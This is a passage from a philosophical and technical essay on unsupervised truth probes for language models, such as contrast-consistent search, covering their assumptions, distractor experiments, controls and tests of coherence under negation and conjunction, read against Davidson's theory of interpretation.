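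The confidence term has the opposite effect, because confident outputs require positions far from zero. Schouten and Bloem compared the trained probes with the principal components of the activations for film reviews. Probes trained only on consistency had almost no overlap with the largest components, while those trained only on confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the very largest. So the confidence term mostly steers the search towards high-variance directions, and on these datasets truth happened to be one of them.

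The test is less damaging to the consistency term than it looks, because its figures match those for activations taken at the answer, where the top principal component of the differences already scored between 87% and 100%. A search for large differences would have succeeded there without the consistency term. When Schouten and Bloem used activations at the full stop after the answer, the top component fell to 56% on comparisons, 53% on Amazon reviews and 51% on cities. CCS, using the same activations, had median accuracies of 92%, 93% and 98%. The information about truth was in the second or fourth largest component instead of the largest.

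### Relative consistency

Schouten and Bloem propose that the search should look for *relative* contrast consistency. The sum $X + Y$ is zero when two texts lie at equal distances on opposite sides, so it measures inconsistency. In a direction with little variance the sum is small anyway, which is why its size has to be judged against the spread of the activations:

$$\frac{E[(X+Y)^2]}{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}$$

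This ratio is 0 for the invented direction with (2, −2), 1 for the one with (5, 0) and 2 for the one with (3, 3). Doubling every position doesn't change the ratio, so a direction gains no advantage from having very small or very large positions.

Finding the direction with the lowest ratio is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that gives an exact answer without random starting weights or gradual training. A second version subtracts the spread instead of dividing by it. Multiplying out the square shows what remains:

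$$E[(X+Y)^2] - \big(E[X^2] + E[Y^2]\big) = 2E[XY]$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising the opposition part of the variance and ignoring the squares. The principal component uses both parts, so the two methods can be compared cleanly. At the full stop, the version with opposition alone scored 93% on comparisons, 93% on Amazon reviews and 99% on cities, while the principal component was near chance on all three. Consistency clearly decided which direction the search found in those cases.

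Fry and colleagues had already built a loss with a dial for this purpose. Apart from fixing the length of the weights, it is

$$(\lambda - 1)\,E[(X-Y)^2] + \lambda\,E[(X+Y)^2]$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the principal component, and setting it to ½ reduces the objective to $2E[XY]$, the same quantity as in the subtraction version. As $\lambda$ rises further, the penalty on inconsistency increasingly dominates. The setting that best imitated CCS scored 71.8%, and the most accurate setting scored 75.6%, about two and a half points more than the principal component. Fry and colleagues used labels to choose the settings, though, so some of that gain probably comes from the labels.

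The eigenproblem is simpler than CCS and about as accurate, but it still relies on consistency, because it drops only the confidence term and keeps the opposition between paired texts. The direction it finds may not track truth. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the most contrast-consistent direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant. For example, the possible answers after "The host served dinner to his guests" are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. These answers differ in both plausibility and sentiment, and sentiment was the more consistent difference. The second most consistent direction predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy.

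### Bananas, sheds and Alice

If any feature with two values can be consistent, the search should be able to find one that researchers plant. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and IMDB film reviews. They wrote each review with both labels, "positive" and "negative", then added "Banana" to the end of half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the other half. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Many of its 50 random starts produced a probe that classified every review by its last word instead of by its sentiment. The principal component also classified the reviews by their last word.

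This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A simple banana detector would give them the same output, which is as inconsistent as possible. Laurito and colleagues explain how the planted word can still cause trouble. A model may have a separate direction for a *combination* of two features, such as this one:

| Label in the text | Ends in "Banana" | Ends in "Shed" |
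|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 1 | −1 |
| "negative" | −1 | 1 |

Every pair has opposite values along this direction, so it is perfectly consistent. Centring doesn't remove it, because the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts each average zero along it. The truth of a label has the same form, except that a true label matches the review's actual sentiment instead of the random word. The consistency term is the same for both kinds of match, so the direction found depends on which is more prominent in the activations.

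Real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of half their questions, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a character, Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. CCS and the other methods predicted her opinion accurately but the review's real sentiment badly. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

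Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probes may only detect whether two words are the same, since Alice's opinion and the label are both either "positive" or "negative". So the probes have not necessarily found Alice's beliefs instead of the model's.

A further experiment avoided that problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to classify texts by topic. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. The probes then classified new texts on which she hadn't commented. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, while still doing well on other topics. The principal component mostly stayed accurate, so in this experiment the method with the explicit consistency term was more likely to reproduce Alice's wrong answers.

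Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this last result on any of three other models. They did reproduce the effect of random words, and a weaker version of the effect of Alice's stated opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal component gave the same answer more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. Two methods with independent errors that are each right 80% of the time would agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Farquhar and colleagues take the extra agreement as support for Emmons's view that the consistency condition has little effect. But some questions are harder than others, so almost any two methods that work at all would make some of the same mistakes. And since the principal component rewards opposition too, its agreement with CCS is weak evidence that opposition doesn't matter.

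### Changing the centring instead

Laurito and colleagues kept the same losses but changed how the data is prepared. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever is opposite in the two texts, including truth, and keeps what they share, such as "Banana". They then cluster these averages and centre the activations within each cluster. In the banana cluster, all the "positive" texts have a value of 1 in the table above, so subtracting the cluster's average reduces those values to zero. Centring does not remove truth as long as each cluster contains both right and wrong labels.

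The results for Mistral-7B show how much this matters:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Centring by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% |

When the distraction was random words, changing the centring raised accuracy by 24 to 30 points, while changing the method changed it by at most four.

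The remedy depends on the pair averages containing no information about truth, an assumption that Laurito and colleagues say needs more investigation. It also did not make the methods less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt, 73% with an instruction to take each claim literally and avoid common myths, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. The principal component scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with either addition. Centring by cluster changed these figures by at most a point. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with every prompt. So the information was always available, and the prompt affected only whether a search without labels could find it.

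### What the researcher assumes in building the pairs

All these methods use contrast pairs, including those without an explicit consistency term. Fry and colleagues attribute the success of CCS to the paired data, much as Emmons does. If they are right, the most important assumption comes from using paired data, before anyone chooses a loss.

Schouten and Bloem gave Llama-2-7b sets of four sentences like "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Italy", "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Italy", and found three separate directions. One tracked whether the sentence was true, another whether it would be true without the "not", and the third whether it contained a "not". If a researcher pairs "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in France", the two sentences differ in truth, and the search can use that difference. If the first sentence were paired with "Paris is not in Italy" instead,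 both would be true, and the search would have to find something else.

The researcher knows which pairing to use because she understands English. She does not have to assume anything about the model's mind, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would contradict each other even if no model had ever processed them. Some pairs also require a little knowledge of the world. "Positive" and "negative" exclude each other, but a lukewarm film review may be neither.

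Expecting the pairs to reveal a truth direction assumes that the model treats contradictory sentences differently. This needn't hold for every pair. Suppose a model contradicts itself on a third of the questions, so that both texts are at 2 or both at −2, while the other pairs are at 2 and −2. The variance of the differences falls from 16 to about 10.7, but the principal component will still be the truth direction unless another direction has a larger variance. So the search requires the model to be mostly consistent about negation. Like the interpretivist's requirement of being "largely rational", this is a matter of degree, but it covers only one kind of inference and doesn't concern how the model's answers to different questions fit together.

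Because the answers depend only on the differences, they hide any remaining inconsistency. Every question gets one answer, so the results can't show that the model accepts both answers or neither. A researcher looking for contradictions can examine the two positions separately.

The centring is harder to get around. It assumes that "yes" and "no" are the right answer about equally often, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* suggests that the success of CCS may depend on this balance. That is only an assumption about the questions, but centring also involves a decision about how to interpret the model. Suppose that along the truth direction a right answer adds 1, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and the word "Yes" adds 2. When the right answer is "no", the "Yes" text is at −1 + 2 = 1 and the "No" text is also at 1, so both are on the true side.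 If the answers are balanced, the averages are 2 for the "Yes" texts and 0 for the "No" texts. Subtracting them moves the two texts to −1 and 1, which removes the contradiction.

Perhaps the model was never inconsistent. The extra 2 may be only a trace of the word "Yes", as Burns and colleagues assume. But it could also be a tendency to accept whatever the text affirms, in which case the model does treat both answers as true on half the questions, and centring has removed the evidence. The activations are the same in both cases. Davidson's interpreter faces this choice when she has to decide whether an odd pattern in a stranger's speech comes from what his words mean or from what he believes. A researcher who centres the data makes the charitable choice by default. To check it, she would need other evidence, such as whether the model goes on to reason as if both answers were right.

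## Is it circular to train a probe on coherence and then find coherence?

It can be, depending on which kind of coherence the researcher reports. Suppose she trains a probe to give opposite verdicts on 600 statements and their negations, then reports that it does so on those same 600. She has learned almost nothing about the model. If the probe also handles "and" correctly, she may have learned something, because the training didn't require it.

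### Three uses of one condition

A researcher can use a coherence condition to train a probe, to choose among existing probes, or to test a probe that was trained and chosen without it. Finding coherence is circular only in the first two cases, because the probe was trained or chosen to satisfy the condition. Burns and colleagues use the consistency term in the CCS loss in both of these ways, since they train ten probes on that loss and keep the one with the lowest loss.

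Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish using coherence to train a probe from requiring it of the finished representation. They think coherence is too weak as a training method, for much the same reason as Farquhar and colleagues. As a requirement, it covers much more than negation. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", in either order, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. These tests can be run without knowing which statements are true. For example, a probe fails if it labels as true both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd, even though nobody knows which is correct.

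Choosing among probes is the easiest of the three uses to overlook. Suppose a researcher tries 20 probes on a set of conjunctions, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If she keeps a probe that passes and reports that it respects "and", she has used her test to select the probe. She now needs fresh sentences, and preferably another relation, to test it.

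If we pick out a probe only as whichever one turned out coherent, it is nearly trivial to say that it is coherent. Byrne guards against the same kind of triviality by stipulating that the ideal interpreter starts with no knowledge of the subject's beliefs.

### How much consistency comes free?

Requiring a probe to be linear rules out almost no labellings of a small training set. To see why, and how small the set must be, suppose there are $n$ contrast pairs and each activation has $d$ numbers. After centring, the "Yes" activations add up to zero, and so do the "No" activations. Assume there are no other linear relations among the activations. Then $2n - 2$ of them are linearly independent, which is possible only if $2n - 2$ is at most $d$.

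Now pick any labelling of the $n$ questions, right or wrong. For each question, choose a target position $t_i$ for the "Yes" text, positive if the label is "yes" and negative if it is "no", and give the "No" text the target $-t_i$. The sigmoid turns $t_i$ and $-t_i$ into two outputs that add up to exactly 1, so a probe that hits these targets has a consistency loss of zero. Its weights must satisfy

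$$\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+) = t_i, \qquad \theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = -t_i \qquad \text{for every } i$$

A solution exists as long as the targets satisfy the same linear relations as the activations. The only such relations are the two sums, and both require the $t_i$ to add up to zero. If $k$ of the labels are "yes" and the other $n - k$ are "no", we can set $t_i = 1/k$ for each "yes" and $t_i = -1/(n-k)$ for each "no". These add up to $1 - 1 = 0$, so the weights exist. This fails only if all the labels are the same, because then the targets all have the same sign and can't add up to zero.

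For example, if three questions are labelled yes, yes and no, the targets are ½, ½ and −1. Multiplying the weights by 20 changes these values to 10, 10 and −20, so the outputs for the "Yes" texts become 0.99995, 0.99995 and nearly 0. Scaling up the weights can therefore make the confidence loss as small as one likes, too.

For $n = 600$ and $d = 4{,}096$, $2n - 2$ is 1,198, well below the limit. A linear probe can reproduce any of the $2^{600}$ possible labellings except all-yes and all-no while being perfectly consistent on the training pairs. The labellings it can reproduce include the correct answers, the correct answers reversed, and nearly any sequence of coin tosses.

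For $n = 600$ and $d = 1{,}024$, 1,198 is over the limit, so the guarantee no longer holds, but in practice this hardly matters. Schouten and Bloem point out that exact consistency requires $\theta \cdot (\tilde\phi(x_i^+) + \tilde\phi(x_i^-)) = 0$ for every pair. Because the 600 sums themselves add up to zero, only 599 of these conditions are independent, which leaves $1{,}024 - 599 = 425$ dimensions in which every probe is perfectly consistent. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula gives the share of labellings that these probes can produce, which equals the chance of getting at most 424 heads in 599 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is about 300, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the probes miss fewer than one labelling in $10^{24}$. The share drops to a half at about 683 pairs, and from 1,025 pairs on, only a probe with all its weights at zero is exactly consistent.

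These figures describe which probe weights exist, and CCS may never find most of them. But evidence supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. With 600 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, a consistent probe exists whether or not the model represents truth, so finding one is no evidence that it does.

### What four controls would rule out

Testing the probe on held-out pairs, which the researcher used neither to train nor to choose it, would rule out memorisation. A probe that fits 600 arbitrary labels by exploiting quirks of 600 pairs should not reliably put the two texts of a new pair on opposite sides. Negation is therefore a real test on new questions, even though the training also used it. Probes can fail this test, as Roger's did on some datasets.

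The researcher should measure held-out consistency with Schouten and Bloem's ratio, or a probe with every output near 0.5 would pass.

A researcher can test whether the pairing matters by matching each "Yes" text with the "No" text of another question and repeating the whole procedure. The activations are the same as before, but the paired texts no longer contradict each other. Along a perfect truth direction, with positions of 2 and −2 and balanced answers, the two texts would still have opposite positions in half of the shuffled pairs but the same position in the other half, which raises the ratio from 0 to 1. If the shuffled search does as well as the real one on held-out pairs, the consistency doesn't depend on contradiction. On the training pairs, we should expect the two searches to do equally well, because the calculation above works for any pairing.

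The random-probe control uses the real pairs but draws the probe's weights at random instead of training them. If random probes were just as consistent on new pairs as trained ones, that consistency would be no evidence that training had found a special direction. Random probes should do badly, since the two texts in a pair share nearly all their words and will probably have similar values along most directions. But this is worth checking, given how accurate random probes were in Fry and colleagues' tests.

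The remaining control applies the full method to an untrained model, which has the same architecture but still has its initial random weights. This network still moves information between tokens, so its final activation may contain traces of "Yes", "not" or "Banana". If a probe on it passes the held-out test, the wording and architecture are enough to produce the consistency without the model learning anything.

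A probe that beat all four controls would have located a feature that the model learned, that takes opposite values on contradictory texts, and that extends to new questions. That feature might still be the wrong one, since the direction Schouten and Bloem found on COPA, which separates pleasant from unpleasant answers, could probably pass the same controls.

### Length

Davidson's comparison between belief and length suggests that anyone who wants to measure belief has to build some coherence into the measurement, though so far doing so has looked like a drawback to limit.

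To measure the lengths of rods, someone needs a way to compare them, such as laying two side by side and seeing which sticks out. In *Mental Events*, Davidson sets out two principles for such a case:

- (L) If $x$ is longer than $y$, and $y$ is longer than $z$, then $x$ is longer than $z$.
- (M) If $x$ passes the test against $y$ (here, by sticking out), then $x$ is longer than $y$.

Together these imply that no three rods form a circle, with $a$ sticking out beyond $b$, $b$ beyond $c$, and $c$ beyond $a$. If three rods did, no numbers could serve as their lengths, because $a$'s number would have to be larger than itself. Davidson adds that, given a few more assumptions that measurement needs, the problem extends to every other rod. For example, if we attach the same fourth rod to the ends of $a$, $b$ and $c$, we should get a second circle. So numbers can measure length only if "longer than"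 is transitive, which means that nobody discovered its transitivity by first measuring many lengths.

Similarly, suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The first output implies that the model's credence that Paris is in France is 0.9, and the second implies that it is 0.1. The CCS formula averages these to 0.5, which here reflects two conflicting readings rather than an undecided model. Herrmann and Levinstein give measurement as one of their three reasons for requiring coherence. They want to get the same result when they measure one attitude in two slightly different ways, and to be able to infer a strong disbelief that Paris isn't in France from a strong belief that it is.

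On this defence, rejecting inconsistent probes is no more circular than throwing away an elastic tape measure because its readings don't agree. It would be circular to keep only the tapes that agreed on a certain set of rods, and then cite their agreement on those rods as a discovery.

The defence also needs only a limited holism, because the argument from measurement uses only what belief and length have in common. It doesn't rely on the further feature that Davidson himself attributes to belief, that a belief's content derives from its place in the pattern. In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995), Davidson calls holism characteristic of any scheme of measurement, and remarks that nobody could assign a weight to a single isolated object. If truth probes presuppose only this holism, they presuppose no more than thermometers do. Suppes makes a related point against Davidson in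 *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985), that physics is also full of holistic theories, for instance about fields and the early universe.

### Can credences be measured like rods?

Two credences can't be compared directly, so in "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey proposed measuring them through preferences. But people's choices depend both on how likely they think outcomes are and on how much they want them, so we can't infer either from their choices without knowing the other.

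Davidson explains Ramsey's way round this in *Psychology as Philosophy*. A researcher offers someone a choice between two deals. The first gives her $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the second reverses these outcomes. If she doesn't care which deal she gets, and wouldn't care whatever the two outcomes were, her credence in rain is 0.5. The researcher can use an event like this to find an outcome she values exactly halfway between the kick and the money, then outcomes halfway between those, and so on, building a scale with the kick at 0 and the money at 1. The researcher can then use this scale to measure her other credences. If she is indifferent between an outcome at 0.6 and a deal that gives her $1,000 if the train is late and a kick otherwise, her credence in a late train is 0.6.

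A representation theorem gives conditions under which a procedure like this works. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, then there are credences and values on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954, for choices among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. These theorems don't imply that anyone satisfies the conditions.

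People often have preferences that no set of credences fits. Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires a higher credence in red than in black, but the second requires a higher credence in black than in red, since yellow counts equally on both sides.

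Ellsberg's example refutes Savage's conditions if they are claims about how people choose. If they are conditions of measurement, the example shows only that someone who chooses this way has no exact credence in black for this method to measure. Suppes treats at least transitivity as a claim about how people choose, and says it is hard to think of a matter that researchers have investigated more thoroughly. Davidson treats it as a condition of measurement. In his opinion, nobody can say clearly what should convince us that a man preferred $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$ at the same time.

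Davidson had tried to find out by experiment. He and Merrill Carlsmith had people choose between every pair in a small set of alternatives, then offered them the same pairs again in later sessions. The alternatives were too complex for anyone to remember earlier choices, and nobody received a payoff until the end. Circular choices gradually became rarer, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson was more surprised that almost no circles were left when he combined all of a person's choices and counted the alternative they had chosen more often in each pair as the one they preferred.

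He took this to show how easily an interpreter can find a consistent pattern in people's choices, and argued that anyone who attributes attitudes is committed to finding one. I think the experiment is better evidence for Suppes's side, because it could have come out differently. If people had chosen by tossing coins, combining their choices wouldn't have made them consistent. Each trio of alternatives would still have had about one chance in four of forming a circle, and five alternatives contain ten trios, so there would have been two or three circles per person. Davidson therefore learned something about his subjects even though his method favoured finding consistency.

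### Keeping failures local

If coherence is a condition of having beliefs and preferences at all, Davidson needs to explain how people can violate it. He answers that we can recognise a violation only against a background of attitudes that fit together.

In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson imagines a man who wants to rent a house. The man prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each difference in rent is small. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because that saving is big enough to matter. When Davidson objects that these preferences are circular, the man replies that decision theory is Davidson's standard, not his. Davidson concludes that he should never have asked the man to accept the standard, because anyone with preferences already has it. Part of having preferences is mostly conforming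 to that standard. The man's circular preferences therefore violate his own standards, and we can describe them only because the rest of what he thinks about rent and space makes sense.

Davidson can therefore hold that whether someone has slipped on a given occasion is an empirical question, but whether a thinker is broadly rational is not. He thinks the latter question becomes less empirical the more basic the norm involved. He also denies that there is a fixed list of basic norms, so different backgrounds can make different lapses intelligible.

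The danger is that an interpreter can explain away any apparent incoherence. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over cocoa on Tuesday and cocoa over tea on Wednesday. A charitable interpreter can say that her tastes changed on Tuesday night. *Psychology as Philosophy* concedes that Ramsey's theory makes no predictions unless beliefs and values stay the same over time. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that the transitivity requirement becomes vacuous if an interpreter can always appeal to changes in beliefs or values.

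Steel rods illustrate how to tell a good excuse for an inconsistency from an empty one. Suppose three rods are 1,000.00, 999.95 and 999.90 millimetres long. If the third warms by ten degrees after someone compares it with the second but before they compare it with the first, it grows by about 0.12 millimetres and becomes longer than the first. The comparisons then form a circle, with the first rod longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. We don't have to give up the idea of length, because we can confirm the warming with a thermometer and the circle will disappear when the rod cools.

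Excuses for inconsistency are in one way easier to check for a language model than for a person. Davidson found that making choices changed people's later choices. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. So if a probe accepts both a statement and its negation in separate runs, a change in the model's beliefs between runs can't explain the contradiction. The model might still have mishandled the word "not", but then contradictions should become rarer when the researcher writes "it is false that" instead.

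### What would a failed search refute?

Suppose that the search fails even so. The probe's outputs for related statements don't fit together, on new pairs, and no excuse checks out. Davidson considers three replies to a circle of rods, and each has a counterpart for probes:

| Reply about the rods | Reply about the probe | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| "Longer than" is not transitive | Beliefs need not cohere | The interpretivist's requirement |
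| Sticking out is the wrong test for length | The probe's direction does not measure credence | The linear truth direction |
| The objects are not rigid | The model has no beliefs on these topics | Belief in the model |

Davidson thinks nothing forces us to pick one of the replies about rods, because concepts like length depend on many principles at once. But further evidence can make some replies about probes much more plausible than others.

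The simplest explanation, which the table omits, is that the search missed a direction that was there. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes scored anywhere from 49% to 90% on the same activations, depending only on their random starting weights. On RTE, a similar dataset, the largest principal component of the differences scored 49% and the second largest 68%. A failed run in either case would reflect the method more than the model. Training a probe with labels on the same activations is a good check. If that probe is accurate and coherent on new material, the unsupervised search was at fault.

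If the labelled probe is accurate but incoherent, the second reply becomes more plausible, because the direction carries information about truth without measuring anything that deserves to be called credence. Even then, the failure applies only to one direction at one layer. The model might use different directions for different topics, or combine several in a way no single direction can capture.

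The third reply needs much broader evidence. The failures would have to persist across layers and with more flexible probes, and the model's own answers and reasoning would have to be similarly disordered. Even then, the conclusion might hold for only some topics. A model could be incoherent about causes and effects and still have beliefs about capital cities, if those beliefs were numerous and coherent enough.

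The first reply is the hardest to support with a failed search. Interpretivists already accept that some systems are too incoherent to have beliefs, so one more such system is no counterexample. It would become one only if there were independent grounds for saying that the model has beliefs despite its incoherence. A representationalist might point to an internal state that has a definite content and guides the model's answers on many subjects. An interpretivist would probably deny that such a state is a belief, and they would then be disagreeing about what belief is, which the probe can't settle.

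Holism about content is even harder to refute. A failed search for coherence wouldn't count against it, because the relations that determine what a belief is about needn't be rational ones.

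## Do truth probes stay coherent where coherence was not imposed?

Truth probes stay partly coherent where coherence was not imposed. In capable models, probes trained on simple statements usually still work when the statements contain "not" or "and". Their scores also rise when the preceding text supports a claim and fall when it contradicts the claim. But irrelevant text changes the scores almost as much, and the probes do badly on claims that require counting through a short list.

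### Negation

In the first well-known test, truth probes did not stay coherent when statements were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA 30b. Their probes were small neural networks trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

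It isn't clear what those probes had learned. If they had ignored "not", they would have been wrong about every negated statement whose original they got right, and their accuracy would have been about 18%. If they had learned to detect statements that are true *and* contain no negation, one of the possibilities Levinstein and Herrmann list, they would have rejected every negated statement and been right half the time. Their actual accuracies were between 18% and 50%.

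Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts, with their labels, and 550 labelled negations of statements about companies to the training set. The new probes had therefore been trained on the correct label for every fact in its affirmative form and on many examples of negation, but they still scored only 53% to 60% on the negated facts.

Their results for CCS were no better. They trained it on pairs of a statement and its negation, again with LLaMA 30b, and it reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, so its outputs were almost perfectly consistent, as the training required. But its accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, so the outputs had almost nothing to do with truth. In the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, which shows that it was detecting the word "not". Centring, which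 subtracts an average, was supposed to prevent this, but these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could probably use the differences that remained.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of labelled probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, then tested each probe on the negations of those statements. They scored each probe by the share of true-false pairs in which it ranked the true statement higher, which I will call the ranking score. Chance is 0.5, and they counted any higher score as a success.

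| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with or without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend fits their explanation, since the same simple probes failed on the weakest models and succeeded on the strongest. Bao and colleagues also ran a version of the untrained-model control, replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. On statements about animals, their probes' ranking scores fell from perfect to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the wording of the statements and the model's architecture weren't enough to produce the perfect scores.

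The two failures that Bao and colleagues found on the 8B models might have disappeared a few layers later, though. Poulis and colleagues compared two directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general one that separates true from false statements regardless of wording and a reversing one whose classifications flip when statements are negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, during this transition.

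A ranking score also can't detect every contradiction. It compares negated statements only with each other, so a probe could rank them perfectly while giving all of them outputs above 0.5. The probe would then classify many statements and their negations as true.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* measures such contradictions directly, in 16 models. The probes are CCS probes, trained on texts that end in "Yes" or "No". The test then compares a statement with its negation, a comparison that the loss doesn't include. Let $a$ and $\bar a$ be the outputs for the statement and its negation when each is followed by "Yes", and $b$ and $\bar b$ the outputs when each is followed by "No". The contradiction index is

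$$CI = a\,\bar a + b\,\bar b$$

If the probe accepts both a statement (0.85 for "Yes", 0.15 for "No") and its negation (0.88 for "Yes", 0.12 for "No"), the index is 0.77. If it accepts the statement (0.92 for "Yes", 0.08 for "No") and rejects the negation (0.14 for "Yes", 0.86 for "No"), the index is 0.20.

The statements came in pairs, one harmful and one safe, such as a prejudiced claim and its negation. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contained "not", so a detector for that word couldn't have separated them. In a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the paired statements no longer contradicted each other. In the larger models, this changed the average index by 0.32, while switching from direct negations to a mixture that included looser rephrasings changed it by only 0.07. This is good evidence that the probes responded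 to the meaning of "not".

This is weaker evidence that the models were coherent. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has an index of 0.5. Among layers of the larger models that separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time, the median index was 0.41, the same as for a probe that outputs 0.71 for a statement and 0.29 for its negation. The comparison with "ttt" also left out layers with an accuracy below 62.5%. Selecting layers this way favours low contradiction, because a probe that puts safe statements on one side and their harmful negations on the other can't rate both as true. Every pair also contrasts a harmful statement with a safe one, so the probes may have tracked harmfulness instead of truth.

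### "And", "or" and counting

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on compounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes ranked true compounds above false ones more often than chance, for both "and" and "or". They did better with "and" than with "or" on three of the six topics. CCS probes had a similar gap on compound answers from TruthfulQA.

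However, a probe could pass this test without distinguishing "and" from "or". Suppose its output simply rises with the number of true parts. With "and", only compounds with two true parts are true, so every true compound ranks above every false one. With "or", only compounds with no true parts are false, so the ranking is again perfect. A stricter test would join one true part and one false part, first with "and" and then with "or", and check that the probe rejects the first compound and accepts the second.

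Poulis and colleagues tested harder statements. They trained a probe on single statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and found that, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it also worked on negations and on conjunctions of two such statements. It did much worse on claims about how many cities in a list are in one country, such as the claim that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. Its performance began to drop with lists of three cities. Claims about two cities were easier, probably because the model can compare two facts without counting.

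The activations still carried some information about whether the count was correct. A probe trained on five-city claims had a ranking score of 0.82 on new five-city claims, while a probe trained on two-city claims scored 0.57. The information seems to lie along another direction, so no single truth direction captured both the simple facts and the count that follows from them. Arithmetic showed a similar limit. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did worse on equations with two operations and worse still on equations with three.

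This needn't trouble an interpretivist. A believer can be largely rational without seeing every consequence at a glance, and most people have to go through the list of cities one by one. The failure counts more against the idea that one direction stores all the model's verdicts. However, the one-operation arithmetic probe had an average ranking score of 0.96 on the simple statements about cities, their negations and their conjunctions, even though nothing in its training mentioned cities. So what it detected wasn't tied to one subject.

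The truth direction depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Some probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy in certain layers when it was present. Two prompts about the same fact can therefore require different probes, which makes it hard to say that either probe has found *the* belief.

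### Does a premise change the verdict?

Tests with negation and conjunction check whether a probe's verdicts on separate texts are consistent. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe's verdict on one sentence changes when another sentence comes before it. They used four models: Llama-2 in two sizes, and OLMo-7b with and without instruction training. Schouten and Bloem also wrote the study of eigenproblems.

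Their main dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions with supporting facts. One question asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. The premise might be that December is during the winter for New York, which supports the answer "December" and contradicts "June". The text calls the premise either "correct" or "incorrect", then does the same for one of the two answers. The probe reads the activation at the final full stop.

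The most informative results come from probes trained on the answers without premises. The table shows average outputs for Llama-2-7b at the layer where each method was most accurate. The mean-difference probe uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and the last row uses the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect".

| Method | Supported answer, premise affirmed | Supported answer, premise denied | Contradicted answer, premise affirmed | Contradicted answer, premise denied |
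|---|---|---|---|---|
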